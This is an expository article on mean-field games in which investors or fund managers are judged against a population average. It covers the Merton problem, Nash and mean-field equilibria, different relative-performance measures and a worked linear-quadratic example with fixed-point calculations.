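# Mean-field games in which agents are judged against the population average

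## One agent's control problem and the game around it

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large number of agents, each pursuing a reward that depends on what the population does as a whole. In one class of these games, each agent steers a random quantity over time, and its reward depends partly on how far that quantity ends above or below the population average. The usual example is a fund manager whose bonus grows with both the fund's profit and the margin by which it beats the average fund. The manager's best choice of investments depends on what the other managers hold, and they face the same problem.

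Fund managers have reason to watch the average even when their contracts don't mention it. Investors move money to the funds that did best, which raises the fees of managers who earn a percentage of the money they manage. Lacker and Soret (2019), in *Many-player games of optimal consumption and investment under relative performance criteria*, treat the effect of relative performance on investors' choice of mutual funds as well established, relying on earlier empirical work. According to Glebkin and Makarov (2012), in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Competition*, models of financial markets routinely assumed that investors care only about their own wealth, until evidence accumulated that relative performance strongly affects institutional investors. Economists use "keeping up with the Joneses" to describe a similar effect in households, where a family's satisfaction with its wealth or spending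 depends on what other families have.

An employer may want the comparison for a different reason. Suppose a fund gains 12 per cent in a year when the average fund gains 10. Most of the gain probably came from a rising market, which the manager did not cause. Paying mainly for the 2-point difference removes the effect of shared luck and spares the manager the risk of a bad year for everybody. The best contract then puts a positive weight on the manager's own result and a negative weight on the results of peers. The sizes of the weights depend on how closely the results move together. The game models leave out this choice of contract and treat each agent's wish to beat the average as fixed. An employer who chose the weight with the managers' reactions in mind would therefore have a further problem to solve on top of the game.

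### A manager with nobody to beat

Without the comparison, the manager's problem is a classical one in stochastic control, the theory of steering a random process. The manager splits a fund between a riskless asset with a constant price (so the interest rate is zero) and a risky asset whose price S follows

dS/S = μ dt + ν dW + σ dB.

Here W and B are independent Brownian motions. A Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose changes over separate periods are independent, and whose change over a period of length h is normally distributed with mean zero and variance h. The price grows at the average rate μ. The own noise W, with volatility ν, moves only the price of the asset in which this manager specialises, while the common noise B, with volatility σ, moves the prices of all managers' assets.

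The control π is the amount of money in the risky asset at each moment. It may depend on the past but not on the future, it may be negative (a short sale), and it may exceed the fund's wealth (borrowing). The state X, the fund's wealth, changes only through gains and losses on this holding:

dX = π (μ dt + ν dW + σ dB).

A larger π raises both the average and the spread of the final wealth X(T), so the manager needs a rule for trading one against the other. In expected-utility theory the manager picks the control that maximises the expected value of U(X(T)), where U is an increasing function that flattens out, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Two families of U account for most of the solved models:

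- exponential utility, U(x) = −exp(−x/δ);
- power utility, U(x) = x^(1−1/δ)/(1−1/δ) for positive wealth, with log x taking its place when δ = 1.

In both, δ > 0 is the risk tolerance. Under exponential utility, the ratio −U′/U″, which measures the appetite for risk, equals δ at every level of wealth. So δ is measured in money, and a manager who grows richer keeps taking the same bets in dollars. Under power utility, the ratio is δx, so the bets grow in proportion to wealth and δ is a pure number. Finance papers call the two families CARA and CRRA, for constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion.

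Dynamic programming solves the problem by working backwards from the end. Let v(t, x) be the highest expected utility that the manager can still reach from wealth x at time t. Itô's formula, the chain rule for functions of random paths, gives the expected change in v over a short time dt while the manager holds π:

[ vₜ + π μ vₓ + ½ π² (σ² + ν²) vₓₓ ] dt,

where subscripts denote partial derivatives. The last term has no counterpart in ordinary calculus. A Brownian motion moves by about √dt in a time dt, so its squared movement is as large as dt itself and does not drop out. Now, v already counts the best that the manager can do from each point, so no holding can make it rise on average, and the best holding keeps it level. The largest value of the bracket is therefore zero:

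vₜ + max over π of { π μ vₓ + ½ π² (σ² + ν²) vₓₓ } = 0, with v(T, x) = U(x).

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation. The expression in braces is quadratic in π, and if vₓₓ < 0 it peaks at π = −μ vₓ / ((σ² + ν²) vₓₓ).

For exponential utility, try a solution that keeps the shape of the utility function, v(t, x) = −f(t) exp(−x/δ) with f(T) = 1. Then −vₓ/vₓₓ = δ, and the best holding is

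π = δμ/(σ² + ν²).

Substituting this holding into the HJB equation cancels the exponentials and leaves f′ = f μ²/(2(σ² + ν²)). Its solution, f(t) = exp(−μ²(T − t)/(2(σ² + ν²))), is positive, so vₓₓ is indeed negative. The verification theorem, which Lacker (2018) proves in *Mean field games and interacting particle systems*, justifies the guess. By this theorem, a smooth solution of the HJB equation equals the best reachable payoff, and the maximising control is optimal, provided that the state equation has a solution under that control.

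The holding δμ/(σ² + ν²) is the Merton portfolio, named after the economist Robert Merton. It depends on neither time nor wealth, so a manager who has just lost half the fund keeps the same number of dollars at risk. But under power utility, the same formula gives the fraction of wealth in the risky asset, and the manager has to trade continually to keep that fraction constant as the price moves.

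Every later example starts from a base case with μ = 0.08, σ = ν = 0.2 and δ = 1, with time in years and money in millions of dollars. Then σ² + ν² = 0.08 and the Merton portfolio is exactly 1, a holding of one million dollars. Over a year, a constant holding π earns a normally distributed profit with mean 0.08π and variance 0.08π². Under exponential utility, the manager values it like a certain profit of 0.08π − 0.04π². The Merton portfolio has an expected profit of $80,000, which the manager values at $40,000. Half that holding is worth $30,000 to the manager, and double is worth nothing because the deduction for risk equals the expected profit.

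### Many managers at once

Now suppose there are n such managers in the market, each with their own asset. Manager i applies the utility function to Xᵢ(T) − θᵢX̄(T), where X̄ is the average wealth of all the managers and the competition weight θᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much manager i cares about relative performance. (Ratios and other averages are also possible.) A manager with θᵢ = 0 still solves the Merton problem. For everyone else, the expected utility Jᵢ depends on all n controls. If the others hold risky assets, holding none is also risky, because the manager falls behind whenever the common noise pushes prices up.

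The standard notion of a solution is the Nash equilibrium: a list of controls (π₁, …, πₙ) such that, for every manager i and every alternative control β,

Jᵢ(π₁, …, πᵢ, …, πₙ) ≥ Jᵢ(π₁, …, β, …, πₙ).

Each control is thus a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its control alone, though all of them might gain by changing together.

The definition must also specify what the other agents do when one deviates. Under an open-loop strategy, an agent commits to a control that depends only on the random shocks, so it keeps the same control if a rival deviates. Under a closed-loop strategy, an agent commits to a rule that sets its control based on the current states, so a rival's deviation changes the states and therefore the agent's control. The distinction seldom matters for a single controller, but in a game it can determine whether an equilibrium exists.

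Lacker shows this with a pursuit game. Two players start at the same point on a line and choose velocities between −1 and 1, while independent noise affects each position. One wants the expected distance between them at the end to be large, and the other wants it to be small. In open loop, a pursuer who knows the evader's plan copies it, so only the noise separates them. If the game lasts one unit of time and each noise has volatility 0.2, the expected distance is then about 0.23. An evader who knows the pursuer's plan runs at full speed away from the pursuer's average endpoint, which secures an expected distance of at least 1. In an equilibrium each plan would be a best reply to the other, so the expected distance would have to be both at most 0.23 and at least 1. No open-loop equilibrium therefore exists. In closed loop, the evader runs away from the pursuer's current position and the pursuer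 runs toward the evader. Both move in the same direction at the same speed, so the expected distance is again 0.23, and this pair of rules is an equilibrium.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in the investment games, because their best-known solutions are constant equilibria, in which each manager fixes a holding at time zero that depends only on fixed characteristics such as δ and θ. A constant holding doesn't react to anything, so it is the same strategy in open and closed loop. Lacker and Soret note that a non-random equilibrium like this satisfies both definitions.

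### Replacing the crowd by its average

Finding a closed-loop equilibrium among n agents generally means solving n HJB equations together. The best payoff of manager i depends on time and on all n wealth levels, so its equation contains the drift and volatility of every other manager's wealth. These depend on the other managers' optimal controls, which in turn depend on the derivatives of their own best payoffs. With 50 managers, there are 50 coupled equations in 51 variables. A numerical grid with only ten wealth levels per manager would need 10⁵⁰ points at each moment.

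A large population brings relief. Suppose that every manager in the base case holds 1. The average wealth then follows

dX̄ = μ dt + σ dB + (ν/n)(dW₁ + … + dWₙ).

The managers' own noises largely cancel in the average, contributing a volatility of ν/√n, which is 0.02 for a hundred managers and 0.002 for ten thousand. The common noise keeps its full volatility of 0.2 for any number of managers. Each manager's influence on the average also shrinks as n grows. If one of a hundred managers doubles a holding of $1 million, the average holding rises by $10,000. In the limit, the average depends on the common noise alone, and no single manager can move it.

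The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions turned this observation into a theory in the mid-2000s, as did the engineers Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, working independently. The name comes from physics, where a "mean field" replaces the separate effects of many particles on any one of them. The theory replaces the n interacting controllers with one representative agent, who solves an ordinary control problem taking the population's behaviour as given. That behaviour must match what results when every agent solves this problem, and this consistency condition is what remains of the game. *An introduction to Mean Field Game theory*, by Cardaliaguet and Porretta, describes the resulting system as a pair of equations. The equation for one player's best payoff is solved backward from the final time, when the payoff is known, and the equation for the population's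 distribution is solved forward from the start, when the distribution is known.

The reduction goes further in the investment games, where Lacker and Soret treat the average as a second state variable alongside the manager's own wealth. This replaces the system of n HJB equations with a single one in time and those two variables.

The limit is useful for a real population only if its solution nearly solves the finite game. Lacker proves that if each of n agents uses the control from the limit, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, and ε goes to zero as n grows. The proof assumes bounded coefficients and a volatility that the agents do not control. In the portfolio games, a fund manager's holding multiplies the noise, so the theorem does not apply and these games need separate arguments.

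These portfolio games build on the single-investor models that Merton and Paul Samuelson published at the end of the 1960s. In *Optimal investment under relative performance concerns*, Espinosa and Touzi (2010) gave each of N investors a weight on beating the average of the others and looked for Nash equilibria. In the 2015 journal version, they proved that exactly one exists when investors may trade freely, and also under trading restrictions if utilities are exponential and the market is of the simple Black-Scholes type. Christoph Frei and Gonçalo dos Reis showed in 2011 that in more general markets, restrictions can leave the game with no equilibrium, although an approximate one may still exist if investors accept slightly lower expected utility. In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2018) introduced the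 mean-field limit with the two noises W and B. For both exponential and power utility, they found explicit constant equilibria, for n investors and for infinitely many, and proved that no other constant equilibria exist. Lacker and Soret then added consumption. Research continues with *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance* (2026), which covers investors who do not know the market's volatility and prepare for the worst case.

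## Ways of measuring performance against the average

Managers can compare themselves with the average in several ways, and the choice of measure changes both who has done well and which portfolio is best. The differences already show among five funds, with wealth in millions of dollars:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 12 |
| December | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 11 |

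Over one year, Fund A went from $1 million behind the average to $1 million ahead, but dropped from second place to fourth.

### Differences in dollars

The score X − θX̄ from the previous section is the additive form, with the ordinary (arithmetic) average of wealth as X̄. It equals (1−θ)X + θ(X − X̄), a weighted sum of the manager's own wealth and the lead over the average. With θ = 0.5, fund A's December score is 12 − 5.5 = 6.5, made up of half its wealth (6) and half its lead (0.5). The weight θ works like an exchange rate: if the average rises by a dollar, the manager needs θ more dollars to be as well off as before. (Some papers leave the agent out of its own average, which hardly matters in a large population.)

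In the mean-field limit, where only the common noise moves the average, X̄(T) equals E[X(T) | B], the expected final wealth given the path of that noise. The comparison affects behaviour only because this average is random. A risk-neutral manager cares only about the expected score, E[X] − θE[X̄], and cannot influence the second term, so the best holding would be the same for every θ. A risk-averse manager also dislikes an uncertain score, and can reduce that uncertainty by holding assets that rise and fall with the average.

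The additive form suits exponential utility, which is defined for both negative and positive scores. Power utility needs a positive score, so with θ = 1 a manager would have to finish above the average whatever the market did, which not every manager can do.

*Nash Equilibria for Relative Investors via No-Arbitrage Arguments* (Bäuerle and Göll, 2021) keeps the additive form for such utilities by limiting θ. In its model, all managers trade in the same market, which offers no riskless profits, so matching θ times the others' final wealth costs θ times their starting wealth. Each manager must be able to afford this, so the limit on θ is higher for richer managers. Suppose the five funds started a new year with their December wealth. The four funds other than E hold 51 in total, or 10.2 when divided by five, as the paper's formula requires. Fund E has only 4, so its θ must stay below 4/10.2,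 or about 0.39.

### Ratios and the geometric average

The multiplicative form replaces subtraction with division:

X · X̄^(−θ) = X^(1−θ) · (X/X̄)^θ.

Here X̄ is the geometric average, the n-th root of the product of all n wealths. With weight θ, a 1 per cent rise in this average hurts an agent about as much as losing θ per cent of their own wealth. A small fund that gains 30 per cent beats a large fund that gains 3 per cent, even if both gain the same number of dollars.

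If every fund starts with wealth 1, the geometric average of their final wealth is the exponential of their average log return. A fund's final wealth is its starting wealth times e^r, where r is its log return. Multiplying the exponentials adds their exponents, and taking the n-th root divides the sum by n, which gives exp((r₁ + … + rₙ)/n). For small changes, a log return is close to the ordinary percentage return (a 2 per cent gain has a log return of 0.0198). Unlike ordinary percentage returns, log returns add up exactly over successive periods.

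In the table, the log returns are 0.087 for A, 0.262 for each of B, C and D, and −1.558 for E. Their average is −0.137, so the geometric average was multiplied by e^(−0.137) = 0.872 and fell from 11.59 to 10.11. The arithmetic average fell by only 8 per cent. Fund E lost nearly four-fifths of its wealth, and a loss that large lowers the geometric average more than the arithmetic one. A fund that lost everything would bring the geometric average to zero however well the others did. Fund A's ratio to the geometric average rose from 0.95 to 1.19.

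For a continuous population, the geometric average is exp(E[log X | B]). Lacker and Zariphopoulou use this definition in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, largely because it makes the problem solvable. When every manager keeps a constant fraction of wealth in the risky asset, each fund's log wealth is a Brownian motion with constant drift. The average of the logs has the same form, so the geometric average, unlike the arithmetic average, follows a single equation. *Mean field and N-agent games for optimal relative consumption-investment with jump risk* (2026) uses the same property to prove that the geometric average of a finite population approaches its mean-field limit.

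Guan, Hu and Liang (2025) work with log returns directly in *N-Player and Mean Field Games Among Fund Managers Considering Excess Logarithmic Returns*, arguing that fund companies and their clients judge funds by returns, which remove the effects of a fund's initial size and of money that clients pay in or take out. Their managers care about R − θR̄, where R is the manager's own log return over the whole period and R̄ is the average log return. For θ = 1, Fund A's excess log return is 0.087 + 0.137 = 0.224.

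The change is smaller than it looks. Under exponential utility with risk tolerance δ,

−exp(−(R − θR̄)/δ) = −k (X · X̄^(−θ))^(−1/δ),

where k is a positive constant that depends only on starting wealth. Apart from a constant factor, the right-hand side is the power utility of the multiplicative score, with a relative risk tolerance of δ/(1+δ). Guan and colleagues note the match with Lacker and Zariphopoulou's power model, which holds when their managers have no shared risky asset to trade. But δ/(1+δ) is always below 1, so excess log returns with exponential utility cover only the more cautious managers of the power model.

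Guan and colleagues also study managers with a mean-variance goal, who want a high expected excess return and a low variance. Under this goal, a plan that is best in January may no longer be best in June. Guan and colleagues therefore look for strategies that managers will have no reason to abandon later.

A log ratio can use an arithmetic average instead of a geometric one. *Relative Arbitrage Opportunities in an Extended Mean Field System* (Yang and Ichiba, 2023) compares each investor's wealth with a weighted sum of the stock market's total value and the arithmetic average of investors' wealth. Each investor wants the log of the ratio between their own wealth and this benchmark to reach a personal target with probability one, rather than to maximise expected utility.

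### Squared distance from the average

An agent may want to stay close to the average rather than beat it. The agent then usually tries to keep (X − X̄)² small, which penalizes being ahead as much as being behind by the same amount. Fund E went from 7 above the average to 7 below it, and its squared distance was 49 both times. A manager who must track a group of peers faces this kind of problem.

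Take the asset of the base case and suppose that all managers start with the same wealth and that everyone else holds $1 million of their risky assets. After a year with a constant holding π, the manager's expected squared distance from the average is

0.0464 (π − 1)² + 0.04 π².

The (π − 1)² term comes from having a different exposure to the market than the others, and the 0.04π² term comes from the manager's own noise, which the others do not share. The sum is smallest at π ≈ 0.54. But if everyone moved to 0.54, the best holding would drop to about 0.29, and further rounds would take all managers towards zero, because with no reward for wealth itself, not investing is the safest way to stay together.

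*Mean field games with terminal state constraints* (Campi, Di Persio and Vardanyan, 2026) applies a quadratic relative-performance criterion to a risk-neutral investor. Because the criterion is quadratic, the investor takes the average into account, which would not happen under the additive form.

### Average state, average control and rank

All these measures use the average of the agents' states. A manager's payoff depends on what the others end up with, and their holdings affect it only through X̄. In other games, agents affect each other directly through their controls.

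Trading with price impact is the standard case. The state is the number of shares a trader owns, and the control is the speed of buying or selling. If every trader owns 10,000 shares and nobody trades, the average state is high, but the average control is zero and trading puts no pressure on the price. If every trader starts with nothing and buys 1,000 shares an hour, the average state is initially zero, but the price starts rising immediately, and each buyer pays more because the others are buying too. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle study this crowding in *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding* (2016). Such models are often called extended mean field games, as *Numerical Probabilistic Approach to MFG* (2018) notes. A model can include both kinds of average. In Yang and Ichiba's market, average wealth is part of the investors' goal, while the average amount of capital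 they invest affects stock prices.

Rank differs from the other measures because no average determines it. Fund A came fourth in December even though it was ahead of the average. If the other funds had finished at 11, 11, 11 and 10, the average would still have been 11, but fund A would have come first. Calculating a rank requires the whole distribution of wealth, in particular F(x), the fraction of the population with wealth x or less. For fund A, this fraction fell from 4/5 in January to 2/5 in December.

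In *A rank based mean field game in the strong formulation* (2016), each player receives a reward that depends on F at their final state, minus a penalty that grows with the square of their effort. Rank is harder to handle mathematically than an average because it can jump. Funds B, C and D all finished at 13, so a rise in fund A's wealth from 12.99 to 13.01 would have moved it from fourth place to first, but increased its lead over the average by only 0.016. *Terminal Ranking Games* (2019) nevertheless gives an explicit equilibrium for a tournament of this type, and uses it to find the prizes that maximize the players' total effort.

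Other tournaments rank players by when they finish. In *A Mean Field Competition* (2017), an organiser with a fixed budget decides how much to pay for each place, and each list of prizes leads to exactly one equilibrium. *Large Tournament Games* (2018) gives the example of firms racing to develop a product, where being first matters more than the date of the invention.

Some benchmarks use features of the distribution other than the average or an agent's rank. The exponential-utility model in *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information* (2026) allows a benchmark that depends on the entire distribution of the peers' wealth, for example the average plus a multiple of the variance.

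### The range of the competition weight

If every fund, including the manager's own, gains $1 million, the additive score X − θX̄ rises by $(1 − θ) million. A manager with θ = 0 benefits from the whole gain, one with θ = 0.5 benefits from half of it, and one with θ = 1 is indifferent because the lead over the average has not changed. Most models keep θ between 0 and 1. *Mean Field Game of Optimal Relative Investment with Jump Risk* (2021) does so with a geometric average.

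When θ is above 1, the weight on the manager's own wealth, 1 − θ, is negative. A manager with θ = 1.5 would feel $0.5 million better off if every fund lost $1 million. Hu and Zariphopoulou (2021), in *N-player and mean-field games in Itô-diffusion markets*, exclude this case but allow any θ up to 1, including any negative value.

A negative weight describes an agent who likes others to do well. With θ = −0.5, the score is X + 0.5X̄, so an extra dollar in the average is worth 50 cents to the agent. Hu and Zariphopoulou call this behaviour homophilous, after homophily, the attraction between people who are alike. In their model, all agents trade the same stock. Whenever the stock is worth buying, a homophilous agent holds less of it than an agent with no interest in the others, because the others' wealth already exposes the homophilous agent to the stock.

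Parashar (2023), in *Mean Field Games for Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria*, calls investors with a negative weight θ followers, and notes that the power-utility model can include them only with a limit on their attitude to risk. The name is a little misleading, because these investors are better off when the average rises but don't aim to be near it. The squared distance from the average better models someone who wants to do as others do.

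### Judgment at the end or along the way

The criteria so far use wealth on a single date, so a manager who trails the average by $1 million for eleven months and leads by $1 million in the twelfth earns the same bonus as one who leads by $1 million all year. If the bonus depended on the average lead over the twelve months, the first manager would score −$0.83 million and the second +$1 million. This second kind of bonus is more realistic when clients can withdraw their money at any time, and the manager then has to consider the whole path of X̄, not only its final value.

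Campi and colleagues use a general form with a running cost, which builds up over time, and a final cost, either of which may depend on the population. In investment models, the running part usually concerns consumption, the money an agent withdraws and spends. Lacker and Soret compare each agent's consumption with the geometric average of everyone's consumption at every moment, but compare wealth with its geometric average only at the end. A separate parameter sets how much final wealth counts. *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance* uses the additive form for both consumption and final wealth, with exponential utility, so consumption may be negative, meaning that the agent pays money in. Because consumption is a control, the payoff in these models depends on an average control as well as an average state.

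The average can also affect decisions throughout the period without entering the score. In *Mean-field game of mean-variance portfolio optimization with peer-based risk aversion* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), investors want a high expected final wealth and a low variance, with no benchmark subtracted. But an investor who is above the average at a given moment is less willing to bear risk than one at or below it. Cheng and colleagues base this on laboratory experiments in which people took fewer risks when ahead of their peers and more when behind. Under this model, Fund E's manager would have been more cautious in January than in December.

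## Mean-field equilibrium as a fixed point

The performance measures described above compare an agent with an average that the agents themselves produce. A manager who expects other funds to take large risks chooses a different portfolio from one who expects them to take small ones. The managers' choices then determine how much risk the average fund takes. In a mean-field equilibrium, the agents' choices produce the average they expected.

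### Guess, solve and compare

The definition has three steps:

1. Guess the average state.
2. Solve one agent's control problem while holding the guessed average fixed. The solution is the agent's best response.
3. Calculate the average state of a population in which every agent follows this best response, and compare it with the guess.

If the two averages match, the best response is a mean-field equilibrium. The requirement that they match is the consistency condition.

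Steps 2 and 3 together turn a guessed average m into an actual average M(m). An equilibrium corresponds to a fixed point of the map M, a value m for which M(m) = m. On a graph of M, the equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. There may be one such point, several or none.

The guess is a single number only if agents compare themselves once, at the end. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, follow the same steps for agents who may be compared with the average at every moment, so their guess is a curve giving the average at each time. In the model of Campi and colleagues, other agents' controls matter as well as their states, so the guess is the joint distribution of states and controls at every moment. The consistency condition applies to that whole distribution.

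Guessing the average is a method of calculating the equilibrium. The definition describes only a situation in which nobody has a reason to act differently. It does not explain how managers would arrive at the right average, just as the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not explain how players find it.

Step 2 holds the average fixed even though the agent is part of the population. One agent's influence on the average vanishes as the population grows, so in the limit the agent can ignore it without error. Hua and Luo (2023), in *Linear-quadratic extended mean field games with common noises*, therefore treat the mean-field game as a standard control problem plus a consistency condition.

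The order of the steps matters because requiring the averages to match before optimising gives the problem of a planner who controls the average, which generally has a different solution.

### Common noise and the conditional average

In an infinite population, the agents' own noise averages out, so without common noise the average final state is a single number, the expected value E[X(T)].

Common noise does not cancel. Suppose that every manager in the base case starts with $10 million and holds $1 million of the risky asset for a year. Final wealth, in millions, is

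X(T) = 10.08 + 0.2 W(T) + 0.2 B(T).

Averaging over the managers removes W(T), which differs from fund to fund, but not B(T), which all funds share. The average fund ends with 10.28 in a good year with B(T) = 1 and 9.88 in a bad year with B(T) = −1. A manager's bonus depends on how other funds did in the year that actually happened, so the right benchmark is the conditional expectation E[X(T) | B]. The ordinary expected value, 10.08, averages over good and bad years.

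The definition of equilibrium in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* uses this conditional average. For exponential utility, a strategy π* is an equilibrium if it maximises

E[ −exp( −(X(T) − θX̄)/δ ) ], with X̄ = E[X*(T) | B],

where X* is the wealth that π* itself produces. The law of large numbers is the reason for this choice of X̄. Once the path of B is fixed, the agents face independent copies of the same problem, so their average should equal the expected value for one of them.

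With common noise, the guess in step 1 is a rule that assigns an average to every possible path of B, rather than a single number. Such rules can be very complicated, but they are simple when strategies are constant. If every manager in the base case holds a constant amount q, the average is 10 + 0.08q + 0.2q B(T), so q alone determines the rule. Finding a constant equilibrium then again means finding a few numbers.

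### Mixed populations

So far all agents have been alike, but real managers differ in starting wealth, risk tolerance, competition weight and assets, which together make up an agent's type. Lacker and Zariphopoulou represent a mixed population by a single representative agent whose type is random. If 60 per cent of managers have risk tolerance δ = 1 and 40 per cent have δ = 2, the representative agent has δ = 1 with probability 0.6 and δ = 2 with probability 0.4. In the base case, managers who ignore each other hold $1 million if δ = 1 and $2 million if δ = 2. The representative agent's expected holding is therefore 0.6 × $1 million + 0.4 × $2 million = $1.4 million, which is also the population's average holding.

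Unlike the Brownian motions, an agent's type is fixed at time zero, and the agent learns it before choosing anything. Lacker and Zariphopoulou therefore solve the control problem separately for each type, then substitute the random type into the solution. In a mixed population, a constant equilibrium is a function that assigns a holding to each type.

Several earlier mean-field models allowed a limited number of types and tracked a separate average for each. If the type is random instead, one average is enough and types can vary continuously, as risk tolerance presumably does among real managers.

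### Two coupled equations

A game with quadratic costs shows all three steps in full. Suppose that each fund holds a position X in a foreign currency, in millions of euros, which may be negative if the fund has borrowed euros. The manager buys euros at the rate a, or sells them if a is negative, and clients' deposits and withdrawals add own noise with volatility s:

dX = a dt + s dW.

Fast trading is expensive, and at time T the manager wants the position to be close to θ times the average position. The manager minimises the expected value of

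½ ∫ a² dt + (c/2) (X(T) − θm)²,

where the integral runs from 0 to T, m is the guessed final average, and c is the weight on the final comparison. With θ = 0 the manager would like to hold no euros, and with θ = 1 to hold as many as the average fund.

Let u(t, x) be the lowest expected cost that the manager can still achieve from position x at time t. It satisfies the HJB equation

uₜ + min over a of { ½a² + a uₓ } + ½ s² uₓₓ = 0, with u(T, x) = (c/2)(x − θm)².

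The minimum is at a = −uₓ, so the manager sells when an extra euro would raise the cost.

Now let p(t, x) be the density of funds at position x. Every fund trades at the rate −uₓ, and own noise spreads the funds out. Their density therefore satisfies a second equation, which mathematicians call the Fokker-Planck or Kolmogorov forward equation:

pₜ = (p uₓ)ₓ + ½ s² pₓₓ, with p(0, x) equal to the density of starting positions.

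The consistency condition joins the two equations: m must equal the mean of p(T, x).

The HJB equation runs backward from the final time, and the population's equation runs forward from the start. Neither can be solved first, because the HJB equation needs m, which depends on the final population, and the forward equation needs uₓ, which depends on the managers' plans. Once m is guessed, the HJB equation can be solved on its own, and its solution gives the trading rates for the forward equation. The guess is correct if it matches the mean of the resulting final population.

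### Solving the quadratic game

The final cost is quadratic in x, so try a solution of the same shape, u(t, x) = ½ k(t)(x − θm)² + r(t). Substituting it into the HJB equation and matching terms gives

k′ = k² with k(T) = c, and r′ = −½ s² k with r(T) = 0.

The solutions are k(t) = c/(1 + c(T − t)) and r(t) = ½ s² log(1 + c(T − t)). Since a = −uₓ, the best response is

a = −c (x − θm) / (1 + c(T − t)).

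The manager trades towards the target θm at a rate proportional to the remaining distance. The volatility s doesn't appear in the best response, although it raises the expected cost through r.

Step 3 needs the average position of a population that trades in this way. Own noise drops out of the average, so the gap between the average position and the target, g = X̄ − θm, follows

g′ = −c g/(1 + c(T − t)).

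The solution is g(t) = g(0)(1 + c(T − t))/(1 + cT). The gap shrinks in a straight line, and at time T a fraction 1/(1 + cT) of it remains. If the average position at the start is m₀, the final average is θm + (m₀ − θm)/(1 + cT), or

M(m) = (m₀ + cTθm)/(1 + cT).

Setting M(m) = m gives the equilibrium average

m = m₀/(1 + cT(1 − θ)).

For example, let m₀ = 10, cT = 1 and θ = 0.5. Managers then close half the gap to their target on average, and M(m) = 5 + 0.25m. Suppose everyone expects the average to stay at 10. The target is then 5, and the average ends halfway between 10 and 5, at 7.5. If everyone expects 7.5, the target is 3.75 and the average ends at 6.875. The next round gives 6.719, and further rounds approach the fixed point, 6.667. Each round divides the error by four because the slope of M is 0.25.

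At the equilibrium the target is 3.333, and the average position falls steadily from 10 to 6.667. No manager gains by deviating. With c = T = 1 and the cost of noise left aside, a fund that starts at 10 and sells nothing would incur a cost of ½ × 6.667² = 22.2 in the final comparison. Selling steadily all the way to the target would cost the same in trading. Selling steadily to 6.667, halfway to the target, costs 11.1 in total, the lowest possible. This calculation holds m fixed, so it covers a deviation by one fund, not a joint change of plan by all of them.

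The forward equation also gives the spread of the funds' positions. If they all start at 10, their final positions are normally distributed around 6.667 with variance s²T/(1 + cT), half of what it would be if they didn't trade. The average doesn't depend on this spread, so here a single equation for m is enough to find the equilibrium. In most mean-field games, the two coupled equations don't simplify this far.

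Mixed populations need only a small change to the calculation. Suppose that half of the managers have θ = 0 and the other half θ = 1, with the other numbers as before. In equilibrium, the managers with θ = 0 end at 5 on average and those with θ = 1 at 8.333, so the population average is again 6.667. Only the average θ matters, because M is linear in θ. The average c, however, is not enough to determine the equilibrium. If all managers have θ = 0.5, but cT is 1 for half of them and 3 for the other half, the equilibrium average is 5.45. If cT were 2 for everyone, it would be 5.

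Common noise turns the number m into a forecast that changes over time. Suppose that some deposits reach all funds at once, which adds σ dB to every position. The manager then trades towards θ times the current forecast of the final average, and the forecast that is consistent with everyone's trading is

X̄(t) / (1 + c(T − t)(1 − θ)).

This is the earlier formula applied to the current average and the remaining time. In the example, if no common shock occurred, the average would be 8.33 at the halfway point and the forecast would still be 6.667. If a wave of deposits has raised the average to 9, the forecast becomes 7.2. The target then rises by 0.27 while the average position has risen by 0.67, so on average managers sell slightly faster than planned.

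### What the slope of M decides

The graph of M in the quadratic game is a straight line with slope cTθ/(1 + cT). It meets the diagonal exactly once unless the slope is 1, in which case it either never meets the diagonal or coincides with it. The table shows the equilibrium for different competition weights, with m₀ = 10 and cT = 1.

| θ | Slope of M | Equilibrium average | Does repeated guessing converge? |
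|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.5 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.67 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 20 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | none | no |
| 3 | 1.5 | −10 | no |

When θ = 1, managers care only about matching the average, so any common position would be an equilibrium if trading were free, but trading costs leave only one. If everyone expected an average of 12, each fund would move only halfway there and the average would be 11. Only an expected average of 10 matches the actual average, and funds then trade only to offset their own noise.

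At θ = 2, which is 1 + 1/(cT), no equilibrium exists because the actual average is always 5 above the guess. If managers expect an average of 10, they aim for 20 and reach 15. If they expect 15, they aim for 30 and reach 20. If the funds instead start with an average of zero euros (m₀ = 0), the actual average always equals the guess, so every number is an equilibrium. For example, managers who expect 6 aim for 12 and reach 6.

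*Mean field games via controlled martingale problems* (2014) uses the same game, with c = 1 and a nonzero starting average, as an example with no equilibrium. Its existence theorem assumes that the cost of control grows with a higher power than the payoff from the state, but here both are quadratic. With a cubic trading cost, managers would close a smaller fraction of the gap when the target was farther away. M would then flatten out for large m, so it would have to meet the diagonal.

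Above θ = 2 an equilibrium exists again, but it is strange. With θ = 3, funds that start with 10 million euros each end up owing 10 million on average, because everyone expects this average and therefore aims for −30 million. Repeated guessing moves away from this equilibrium unless the first guess is exactly right.

An equilibrium may be plausible even if repeated guessing doesn't converge to it. With θ = −3, managers want to do the opposite of the crowd, and the only equilibrium average is 2. Starting from 10, repeated guessing gives −10, then 20, then −25, and the swings keep growing. If each new guess moves only halfway from the old guess to the result, the guesses are 0, 2.5, 1.875 and 2.03, and they soon settle at 2. The slope of M determines whether a particular method converges, but the equilibrium depends only on where M meets the diagonal.

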